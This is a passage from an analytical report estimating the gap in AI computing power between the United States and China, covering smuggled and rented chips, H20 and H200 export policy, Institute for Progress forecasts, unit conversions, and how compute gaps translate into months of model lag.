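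*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that renting could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's computing power. That percentage fits a base of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which appears to exclude smuggled chips. If the base includes the median estimate of smuggled chips, 670,000 rented chips add 36 per cent.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, starts from a sixfold gap. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, so a chip in Virginia that Alibaba rents counts on both sides. Applying that rule to the figures above, assuming all 670,000 rented chips are in the United States, gives a ratio of 5.9. The double counting matters little at this level of renting, but it would matter more if Chinese companies rented several million chips.

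### Old and idle chips

Retiring old chips has little effect on the gap because most of the computing power is in recent ones. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up only 1 ÷ 3.3³, or about 3 per cent, of the computing power ever sold. If China's stock had only doubled each year, their share there would be 12.5 per cent. In that case, scrapping all the old chips on both sides would raise the gap from 8.1 to 9.0.

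Counting new chips before they are installed causes a larger error in the totals. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its designer records the revenue, which can happen when the chip reaches a server assembler. Installation can take weeks or months more. With 3.3-fold annual growth, a three-month delay makes the recorded total 35 per cent larger than the capacity running. Much of this error cancels out in the ratio, since chips take time to install in both countries.

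Idle time is harder to account for. ChinaTalk estimated China's stock by working out how many chips Chinese companies would need to provide their AI services and train their models, which came to at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that only 20 per cent of the fleet was in use, to allow for chips in reserve, in transit or between jobs, and arrived at 2.8 million.

The estimate depends heavily on that last step. At 30 per cent instead of 20, the same demand implies 1.86 million chips, the total in the table with median smuggling, and at 40 per cent it implies 1.4 million. The minimum already assumes that chips serving users are busy 55 per cent of the time. Applying the 20 per cent as well means that these chips do useful work only 11 per cent of the time, which seems very low for companies that complain of shortages. ChinaTalk's estimate from supply also came to about 2.8 million,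 but this agreement only weakly supports either figure, because a plausible change in one assumption can halve the estimate from demand.

Idle time affects the gap only if American and Chinese chips are idle for different shares of the time. If Chinese chips do three-quarters as much work as American ones, because of unfamiliar software or a lack of repairs for smuggled chips, the median gap rises from 8.1 to 10.8.

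### A forecast for 2026 and how it turned out

The newsletter The Substrate forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents of computing power in 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. The central estimate would be enough to train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at once. Licensed H200s would account for about 60 per cent of the total and Huawei's domestic production for about 25 per cent. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that factories outside China made illegally through proxies.

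A B300 performs 2.27 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The table uses that conversion and compares the forecast with rough estimates for the year.

| Source | Forecast, B300-equivalents | Forecast, H100-equivalents | Estimate for 2026, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 192,000 | 437,000 | 60,000 |
| Huawei's Ascends | 80,000 | 182,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled and proxy-made chips | 48,000 | 109,000 | 500,000 |
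| Total | 320,000 | 728,000 | 1.44 million |

Few of the H200s that made up the largest item in the forecast were delivered. Deliveries began only in August, and Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October were equivalent to about 60,000 chips. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reported in September that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licences existed. The forecast was wrong mainly because Beijing limited purchases that Washington had allowed.

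AsiaOne reported that around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong. Counting them as Chinese would put licensed imports well above the forecast. But at $40,000 each, they would cost about $24 billion, ten times Nvidia's licensed sales in that quarter, so the number needs better evidence before anyone adds it to a national total.

Huawei's output seems to have been almost five times the forecast. The Substrate predicted that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit the number of finished chips, but the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM, accounts for 379,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. Without that chip, Huawei's output would still be more than twice the forecast, largely because of stockpiled foreign memory. Epoch AI's figure may be too high, but it would have to be far too high for this part of the forecast to be right.

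The smuggling figure comes from customs data. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that when a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China records it as an import from Taiwan, where it was made, while Taiwan records it as an export to Malaysia. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The category includes ordinary servers, but those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers.

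Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices implied by Epoch AI's smuggling cases, $11 billion would buy 485,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The table uses 500,000, close to Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. Some of the money may have paid for ordinary servers, and the $11 billion would leave out any goods that smugglers misdeclared.

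Nanos and colleagues also report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 through 2025, plus another 500,000, comes to 1.16 million. The two figures are compatible, although newer chips provide more computing power per watt.

When chips are converted at 8 bits, the forecast interval runs from 341,000 to 1.36 million H100-equivalents, and the estimated outcome of 1.44 million lies just above it. If the conversion uses total processing performance (TPP) instead, a B300 counts as 3.54 H100s and the interval runs from 531,000 to 2.12 million, so the same outcome falls well within it. Under either conversion, the forecast was much more accurate for the total than for the individual sources, because Huawei and smugglers supplied more than enough chips to replace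 the missing H200s.

### Why the flow gives a larger gap

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock also grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will rise from 20 million H100-equivalents to 50 million. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the United States took 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of the year. At that share, the United States would add about 23 million of the 30 million new H100-equivalents.

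| H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 million | 23 million | 38 million |
| China, without rented chips | 1.86 million | 1.44 million | 3.3 million |
| Gap | 8.1 | 16 | 12 |

The 2026 gap is a factor of 16 by flow, but 12 by stock at the end of the year because earlier chips are still in use. When the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 per cent of it is less than a year old, so the stock ratio moves most of the way towards the flow ratio within a year or two. The American figures are approximate because they mix chips owned by American companies with chips delivered to the United States, but the difference in scale is clear. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than China's estimated stock at the start of the year.

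Many of the highest published ratios compare flows, meaning the computing power each country obtains in a given year. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports and no smuggling. Dividing the 23 million in the table by Huawei's output alone gives about 27, so most of the difference between 31 and 16 comes from the sources that the Institute's calculation leaves out.

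Feith's testimony gives figures, also from the Institute for Progress, that imply a still larger ratio. They put American production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111. This ratio compares production rather than the chips each country obtains. The Huawei estimate is also far below Epoch AI's, which is equal to about 390,000 B300-equivalents at 8 bits.

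### What the choice of unit does

Counting a B300 as 3.54 H100s instead of 2.27, to reflect its extra 4-bit speed, raises its weight by 56 per cent. The weights of the B200, Rubin and Huawei's chips stay the same. The higher weight therefore matters most in 2025 and 2026, when Nvidia sold many B300s, and it always favours the United States.

Epoch AI's own publications use both weights. Its databases define an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, describe the Ascend 950 as half as fast as an H100 and one-seventh as fast as a B300. That makes a B300 worth 3.5 H100s. They combine the sevenfold lead with Nvidia's fourfold lead in chips produced and conclude that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. At 8 bits, the B300's lead over the 950 is only 4.5-fold, and the same multiplication gives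 18. (Rubin, which is faster than the B300, would raise the answer somewhat under either rule.)

Counting chips by memory bandwidth changes the total even more. A note in Epoch AI's smuggling report says that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before they were banned in 2025. These count as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, because each H20 performs 15 per cent as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so there must have been about 1.5 million of them. Each reads its memory 1.2 times as fast as an H100, so by memory bandwidth the same chips count as nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

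Replacing 220,000 with 1.8 million raises China's total at the end of 2025 from 1.86 million to about 3.4 million. The American total should change much less, because a B300 counts as about 2.4 H100s by bandwidth, nearly the same as by 8-bit arithmetic. If the American total stays at 15 million, the gap falls from a factor of 8.1 to 4.4. This figure is rough because it still weights China's other chips by arithmetic instead of bandwidth.

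Official Chinese figures can have the opposite problem, because they may give a large number without a clear unit. Hart reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, so the target equals about 9.9 million H100s if measured at 16 bits but only 5 million at 8 bits. American companies already owned more than either amount at the end of 2025.

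### Why the data are thin

Analysts can estimate a country's chip total by dividing up worldwide sales or by listing individual data centres. Lists work badly for China because they miss most of its capacity. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, covered only about 10 to 20 per cent of it. At that coverage, if a list contains 200,000 H100-equivalents, the true total could be anywhere from 1 million to 2 million. Unequal coverage also distorts comparisons between countries. If a list covers 20 per cent of American capacity but only 10 per cent of Chinese capacity, the ratio of American to Chinese capacity looks twice as large as it is.

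The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on AI clusters and warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters because there was too little information.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. Some of the largest landlords have never been publicly listed, and most of the original sources are in Chinese. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 sites and estimated China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026.

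That ratio of 2.3 covers data centres of every kind, including those that store photographs and run websites. It also measures electricity rather than computing power, and Huawei's 910C needs 2.7 times as much power as a B300 for the same TPP. If AI chips used the same share of the power in both countries, and all of them were B300s in the United States and 910Cs in China, the United States would have about six times as much compute as China. Neither assumption is true, but the calculation shows how the gap in computing can be much larger than the gap in electricity.

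Customs data offer a partial check on the totals from chip sales. Since 2022, China has received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but 10 per cent by computing power, according to 何, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Ownership data put China's share of computing power at just over 5 per cent without smuggled chips, and about 9 per cent with the median estimate for smuggling added. The two approaches would roughly agree if Chinese customs officers record most smuggled servers as ordinary imports, as the Taiwanese trade figures suggest. The customs data run into 2026, though, so the match may be partly luck.

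### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the median gap of 8.1 at the end of 2025 and changes one input at a time. The range for smuggling is Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, and the upper end for rented chips is the lower published estimate. The other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Range | Resulting gap | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 0.29–1.6 million | 10.1–5.4 | 1.9 |
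| Unit | 8-bit speed or memory bandwidth | 8.1–4.4 | 1.8 |
| Rented chips | None–0.67 million | 8.1–5.7 | 1.4 |
| Legal and domestic chips | 0.9–1.5 million | 9.6–6.9 | 1.4 |
| Work done by Chinese chips, relative to American ones | 75–100% | 10.8–8.1 | 1.3 |
| American total | 15–17 million | 8.1–9.1 | 1.1 |
| Retirement | None or all chips over three years old | 8.1–9.0 | 1.1 |

Rented chips could easily belong at the top of the table. If Chinese companies rent 1.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 670,000, the gap falls to 4.0, a larger change than any listed there.

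For the flow in 2026, the gap depends most on Huawei's output. Using the Institute for Progress's lowest figure instead of Epoch AI's raises the gap from 16 to 33. Smuggling is a close second. Across Epoch AI's interval for 2025, from 189,000 to 1.29 million, the gap falls from 21 to 10. The number of licensed H200s, which made up most of The Substrate's forecast, hardly affects the gap at the volumes Nvidia actually sold.

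## How changes of policy move the estimate

Licensed H200s barely changed the national compute gap in 2026, although permission to sell them cut the best-chip gap from 23.6 to 3.54 in Del Sozzo and colleagues' calculation. Before a chip adds to China's computing power, Washington must permit its export, a Chinese company must order it, Beijing must let it in, and Nvidia must ship it. Each decision of 2025 and 2026 changed only one or two of these steps.

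### The H20 in 2025

The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the limits also covered AMD's MI308, and that the H20's fast connections had raised concerns about its use in supercomputers.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the requirement in a letter to Nvidia, without changing the published thresholds. A model that calculated legal exports from the thresholds alone would have missed the change. On paper, the best legal Nvidia chip fell from the H20 to the slightly weaker L20, but the loss of volume mattered much more. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts H20 production at about 1 million in 2024 and 460,000 in 2025.

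That summer the government reversed itself and said it would grant the licences in return for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. A payment like this changes the price used in an estimate. To earn as much per chip as before, Nvidia would have to charge about 1.18 times the old price (1 ÷ 0.85), and a buyer with a fixed budget would get 15 per cent fewer chips.

The payment hardly mattered, because Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the H20. The supply of chips did not recover to its March level, even though American permission had roughly done so. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results, H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 came to only about $50 million. Total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia attributed the lack of large H20 orders to geopolitics and stronger competition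 in China. At IFP's price of $11,500, $50 million buys about 4,300 chips, or 650 H100-equivalents.

### The H200 and its conditions

President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a half-sized version of the B300, in the autumn of 2025. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, and AMD the MI325X, for a fee of 25 per cent, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. To have an application judged case by case, an exporter must certify that

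- exports to China will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips,
- the exporter will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users,
- the total sent to China and Macau will be at most half of what American customers have received, and
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that military users can't rent the chips.

The exporter must also list any remote users who are based in China or six other countries, or whose parent companies are. The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to a Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, so ByteDance is more likely to get a licence for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Johor.

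The fee is legally an import tariff. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States before export because the rule requires a laboratory to test them there. Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the text of a presidential proclamation, sets a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips and exempts those for American data centres, laboratories and start-ups. The duty therefore falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States", as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* puts it. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund an importer can normally claim on goods it re-exports, so Nvidia cannot recover the duty on chips it ships to China.

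If buyers bear the whole duty and have fixed budgets, they get 20 per cent fewer chips. The volume cap could reduce sales by much more. The introduction to the rule describes the cap as half of the "total product shipped" to American customers, while the binding text uses total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip model, the two measures give the same cap because every unit has the same TPP. The count runs from when the model first went on sale in the United States to the date of the application.

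BIS hasn't published how many H200s this allows. IFP estimates that Nvidia made about 2.66 million H100s and H200s in 2024 and 2025. If half of them were H200s and three-quarters of those went to American customers, the cap would be about 500,000 chips. It would rise slowly, since American buyers have mostly moved on to newer models. The cap therefore depends on what Americans bought in the past, not on how much computing power either country has now.

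### The Institute for Progress models

IFP published its two forecasts before the cap existed. The first, from October 2025, estimates how each country's share of the chips made in 2026 would change if the United States allowed sales of the B30A. It measures chips in B300-equivalents, based on TPP.

American companies' production in 2026 is the largest input. IFP estimated Nvidia's 2025 production from its expected revenue and average prices, and added the stock at the end of 2024. It then assumed the combined stock would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which requires 4.34 million new B300-equivalents. Nvidia uses about 63 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, and nearly all American AI chips need that packaging. Dividing 4.34 million by 0.63 gives 6.89 million for all American designers.

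For Chinese production, IFP averaged two forecasts for Huawei and added half as much again for other designers, which gives 167,000. It assumed that American buyers get 75 per cent of the American chips that don't go to China and that buyers in other countries get the rest. The published results follow from one formula, with all quantities in millions:

US advantage = 0.75 × (6.89 − d × X) ÷ (0.167 + X)

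X is the amount of American computing power that reaches China. The variable d is 0 if manufacturers can make extra chips for China, and 1 if every chip sold to China is one fewer for other buyers. If China buys 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned production, the same as its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, X is 1.13. The advantage is then 4.0 if supply can expand (d = 0, 5.17 ÷ 1.30) and 3.3 if it can't (d = 1, 4.32 ÷ 1.30).

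| American chips that reach China | X (millions) | Advantage if supply expands | Advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of all production, smuggled | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's production | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's production | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all production | 3.10 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the last case China gets slightly more computing power than the United States. (IFP describes the first figure in that row as a sale of 31 per cent of planned production, but a result of 1.6 requires 45 per cent. Once the extra chips are included, 45 per cent of planned production is 31 per cent of total production.) The 45 per cent share is modelled on China's stockpiling of chipmaking machines in 2024, when China accounted for well over 40 per cent of some foreign firms' revenue.

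The advantage falls steeply at first because China's own production is so small. Imports of 167,000 B300-equivalents, 2.4 per cent of American production, would cut the ratio from 31 to about 15. For the same reason, the starting figure of 31 depends heavily on the estimate for Huawei.

The second paper appeared on 7 December 2025, the day before Trump's announcement, and applied the model to the H200 with several changes. It assumes that Chinese buyers spend the same amount as before but get only 70 per cent as much computing power, because the H200 is less economical than the B300. It also assumes that their government contributes up to $15 billion more in subsidies, enough for 375,000 H200s at $40,000 each, and that the buyers keep smuggling Blackwell chips, which they would have had no reason to do if the B30A had been legal.

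The paper gives two sets of results, according to whether developers can use the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic:

| | 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic at scale |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unrestricted H200 exports, smallest volume | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unrestricted H200 exports, largest volume | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The paper's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 instead of 1.3. The main text also seems to be missing a "not", because it assigns the 8-bit results for H200 exports to the case in which American companies do use 4-bit arithmetic.

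The figures 21, 31 and 49 describe the same chips but count 4-bit arithmetic differently. IFP's TPP for the B300 is one and a half times as high at 4 bits as at 8, so dropping the 4-bit bonus divides 31 by 1.5 and gives 21. If developers can use 4-bit arithmetic fully, a B300 does three times as much work as at 8 bits. IFP assumes that 70 per cent of American computing power can benefit, which multiplies the American total by 0.3 + 0.7 × 3, or 2.4. Huawei's chips gain nothing, so the advantage rises from 21 to about 49. Comparing 49 with 1.2 would mix two units. In a single unit, the largest fall is from 21 to 1.2 or 1.3, or from 49 to 2.1.

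Even that fall requires an extreme volume of sales to China. IFP kept the assumptions of its first paper except where it lists changes, so the lowest figures require all American chip designers to sell there on a huge scale. These include Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them.

### What an H200 cluster costs

The figure of 70 per cent comes from IFP's comparison of whole training clusters. At 8 bits, a server with eight B300s performs 36 petaflops and one with eight H200s performs 16, so matching the first takes 2.25 of the second. IFP used hourly rents of $41.24 and $22.58 as a guide to purchase prices and compared the three main costs:

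| Cost | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | H200 cluster ÷ B300 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.23 |
| Network between servers | 19% | 2.25 |
| Energy | 10% | 1.52 |

The weighted total is 0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52, or 1.45. This is an extra cost of 45 per cent, which IFP rounds to about 50 per cent. Much of the extra cost comes from the network, because more servers need more switches and cables.

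IFP could not have included the 25 per cent fee, which Trump announced a day later. If the fee raised the price of the H200 servers by a quarter, the extra cost would be about 67 per cent. If American developers learned to train at 4 bits, an H200 cluster would cost more than four times as much as an equally fast B300 cluster. Nvidia's Rubin has probably widened the difference too, but calculating by how much requires a rental price for it.

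For running finished models, IFP examined Nvidia's claim that a Blackwell system performs 30 times as well as an H200. Nvidia compared 4-bit arithmetic on the newer chip with 8-bit on the older one, which accounts for a factor of 2. It also assumed a very large model that has to answer quickly, with the H200s on a poor network, which accounts for another factor of 3.5. Blackwell chips cost about 2.5 times as much per unit. Dividing 30 by these three factors leaves Blackwell with an advantage of 1.7 times per dollar. However, a better network for H200s may be difficult to get, since Nvidia no longer appears to sell it. Without it, industry experts told IFP, a typical large model would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much to run on H200s.

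### Whether American buyers lose the chips

An H200 uses the same kind of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a Blackwell chip, similar packaging and a similar manufacturing process. When any of these is scarce, making H200s for China leaves less for American orders. It also reduces the total computing power produced, because a wafer of Blackwell processors provides more than a wafer of H200s. IFP thought Nvidia would be less tempted to divert capacity to the H200 than to the B30A, since Blackwell wafers probably earn more.

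Supply certainly looked tight when IFP was writing. VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 results lists memory and factory capacity among Nvidia's constraints and describes the cloud companies as sold out. For 2026, fixed supply is therefore probably a closer assumption than freely expanding supply. But the choice between them changes the result less than the public argument over it suggests, because most of the fall in the advantage comes from the chips China gains. In the first model, selling China 26 per cent of Nvidia's production cuts the advantage from 31 to 4.0 even if American buyers lose no chips. If supply is fixed, the advantage falls only a little further, to 3.3.

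IFP also treats supply as fixed if Chinese companies buy chips instead of renting them from American cloud providers, who then lose customers. If computing power is counted by user, this switch adds nothing to China's total, because the companies already had access to that power. The model would still count the switch as a gain for China.

The January rule requires exporters to certify that no American order will suffer. This is hard to check because American buyers can't see which chips Nvidia would otherwise have made with the same memory. The damage can also occur even if the chips never reach China. About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and they contain as much memory as about 310,000 B300s. If memory limited Nvidia's production, other buyers went without those B300s while China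 got little use from the H200s.

### From permission to delivery

Before BIS published its rule in January 2026, White House adviser David Sacks had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. By May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, but each purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission. In mid-July, a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

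Chinese officials then told several companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models. AsiaOne cites a report in The Information that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips and that Beijing wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August.

Nvidia had told investors that month to expect no data-centre computing revenue from China in the next quarter, the third of its 2027 financial year. It sold the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in that quarter. According to AsiaOne, Colette Kress, the new interim chief executive, announced the halt in shipments on 17 November without explaining it or saying whether it was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

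Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and the number sold depends on the price:

| Price per H200 | Source of the price | H200s for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Low end of card prices in May 2025 | 60,000 |
| $55,000 | High end of card prices in May 2025 | 44,000 |
| About $65,000 | A Chinese university's purchase in October 2026 | 37,000 |

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that the university paid 437,350 yuan for each card. That price probably includes a dealer's profit, so the true number is likely nearer the top of the table. A total of 60,000 also fits the report that several large internet companies received about 10,000 each.

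The next table compares IFP's inputs for its smallest export scenario with the estimates for 2026 from the national totals. It converts IFP's figures using IFP's 8-bit speed for the B300, which is 2.53 times the H100's.

| H100-equivalents, 2026 | IFP's scenario | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Added in the United States | 13 million | 23 million |
| Chinese production | 630,000 | 880,000 (Huawei only) |
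| Smuggled into China | 700,000 | 500,000 |
| H200s sold to China | 2.0 million | 60,000 |
| US advantage | 3.9 | 16 |

(The 3.9 is a reconstruction that leaves out the Chinese subsidy. IFP's published figure is 4.0.) IFP underestimated both countries' production and was roughly right about smuggling. Its forecast missed mainly because Chinese companies received only 3 per cent as many H200s as in its lowest export scenario. IFP had expected any Chinese restrictions to be brief or narrow, since Huawei couldn't meet demand.

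The American cap would have ruled out that scenario anyway. Exporting 2 million H200s would require American customers to have received 4 million, but IFP counted only 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s combined worldwide at the end of 2025.

An analyst could count H200s towards China's 2026 total at any of several points between the licence and the data centre. The choice does not affect the 1.38 million H100-equivalents that Huawei's output and smuggling together add.

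| H200s counted | Number | US advantage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American allowances, if ten companies have 100,000 each | 1 million | 9.7 |
| Licensed sales plus the chips reported in Hong Kong | 660,000 | 11.3 |
| Reported upper limit of Beijing's approvals | 200,000 | 14.6 |
| Licensed sales | 60,000 | 16.0 |
| None | 0 | 16.7 |

Permission to sell the H200 reduced the best-chip gap by 85 per cent, but the chips Nvidia actually sold reduced the national gap for the year by only 4 per cent. A forecast that assumes all licensed sales will take place can be far off when the buyer's government has its own policy.

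The Hong Kong chips are the hardest to account for, because they would be worth ten times Nvidia's licensed revenue. An innocent explanation is that Nvidia may not have sold many of them yet, in which case they would not appear in its revenue. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s in August, most of them built for Chinese customers, though neither publication says these are the chips in Hong Kong. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, but the city doesn't have the electricity to run them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 600,000 would need about 840 megawatts. They shouldn't count as Chinese computing power until they are in use.

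Street prices suggest that supply stayed tight. At the end of October, a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which remain restricted, cost more than 20 million yuan. These are asking prices, and demand for AI had grown during the year, but sellers would have struggled to triple the price if the legal supply had been large.

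A weaker chip may add more to China's computing power than the H200. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. The cards comply with the export rules, so each should have a TPP below 4,800, at most 0.3 of an H100. Three million of them could provide up to 900,000 H100-equivalents, 15 times as much as the licensed H200s. If they were all delivered this year, they would cut the American advantage from 16 to about 10 without changing the best-chip gap. But the orders may not be filled, as Beijing barred purchases of a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, in 2025.

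### The case for selling and the case against

The government's argument for the H200 decision is mainly commercial. Trump said it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controls should change with technology and that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. Jensen Huang made the case for years as Nvidia's chief executive. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had put that market at about $50 billion a year. Supporters add that American sales would take customers from Huawei.

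The conditions strengthen this case because they address some of the objections. A cap of about 500,000 chips would have left the American advantage in 2026 at around 12 even if China had bought all of them, far above the ratios in IFP's export scenarios. Those ratios apply to a more generous policy than the January rule that BIS adopted, so they are not an argument against that rule. However, the cap's effectiveness depends on how accurately exporters count the chips and on BIS's willingness to enforce it.

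Opponents reply that China is short of chips, so American chips add to its supply and replace few Chinese ones. IFP argues that the extra computing power would let Chinese companies train better models and run more of them, and would help Chinese cloud providers compete with American ones abroad. It also expected Beijing to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington sold. Beijing has since protected its chipmakers so firmly that most of the sales IFP feared didn't happen.

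The results so far give little support to either side. Sales of $2.4 billion are about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, and a 25 per cent duty on them would raise $600 million. Those gains are small for a policy that its supporters justified by the size of the Chinese market. The harm to the national ratio is also small, but that ratio can obscure how much a modest shipment helps one laboratory. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 15 days, and one ten times as large in under five months. Beijing approved the chips for training, the task for which they are most useful to a company that would otherwise have to rely on Huawei's.

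## From computing power to AI capability, and whether the gap lasts

The United States has about twelve times as much AI computing power as China by the rough totals for the end of 2026, yet its best models are only months ahead. Each extra unit of computing power improves a model less than the last, so a developer has to keep multiplying the computing power it uses in training to keep test scores rising at a steady pace.

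xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is an extreme case. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for Grok 4, xAI used 119 times as many operations to train it as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The best models had been gaining 14 points a year on that index, according to Epoch AI, so two points is about two months of progress. With the earlier release date, xAI's lead over Moonshot was about six months.

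### Turning a ratio into months

Developers need less computing each year to reach a given result, because they find better training methods and better data. Suppose the computing needed falls by a factor f each year, and one country has G times as much computing as another. The country with less can then match the other's present result after t years, when f^t = G. Rearranged, this gives

lag in years = log G ÷ log f

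Epoch AI's table of models allows two rough estimates of f:

- **2.5 a year.** OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Two years later, a version of DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with about a sixth as many.
- **4.5 a year.** Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, with perhaps 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Less than fourteen months later, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored higher with 5.5 times fewer.

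Both later models scored about ten points higher than the earlier ones, so the computing power needed to reach a given score must have fallen even faster than these figures suggest. However, developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, and these figures leave out the computing power used for the larger model.

| National compute gap | Lag if f = 2.5 | Lag if f = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
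| 5.7 (end of 2025, with rented chips) | 23 months | 14 months |
| 8.1 (end of 2025, without them) | 27 months | 17 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 18 months |
| 12 (end of 2026, without them) | 33 months | 20 months |

The lag is much less sensitive to the compute gap than to f. Epoch AI's full range for smuggling moves the gap at the end of 2025 from 10.1 to 5.4, but if f is 4.5, this changes the lag by only five months.

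All of these lags are much longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. For a gap of 8.1 to produce a lag of seven months, f would have to be about 36. Some pairs of models suggest very fast progress. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about eight months after Claude's release with an eighth of the computing, which implies that f is about 19. But using that figure here would be circular, because it measures how quickly a Chinese developer caught up with an American one, by whatever means, which is what the formula is supposed to predict.

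### What the formula leaves out

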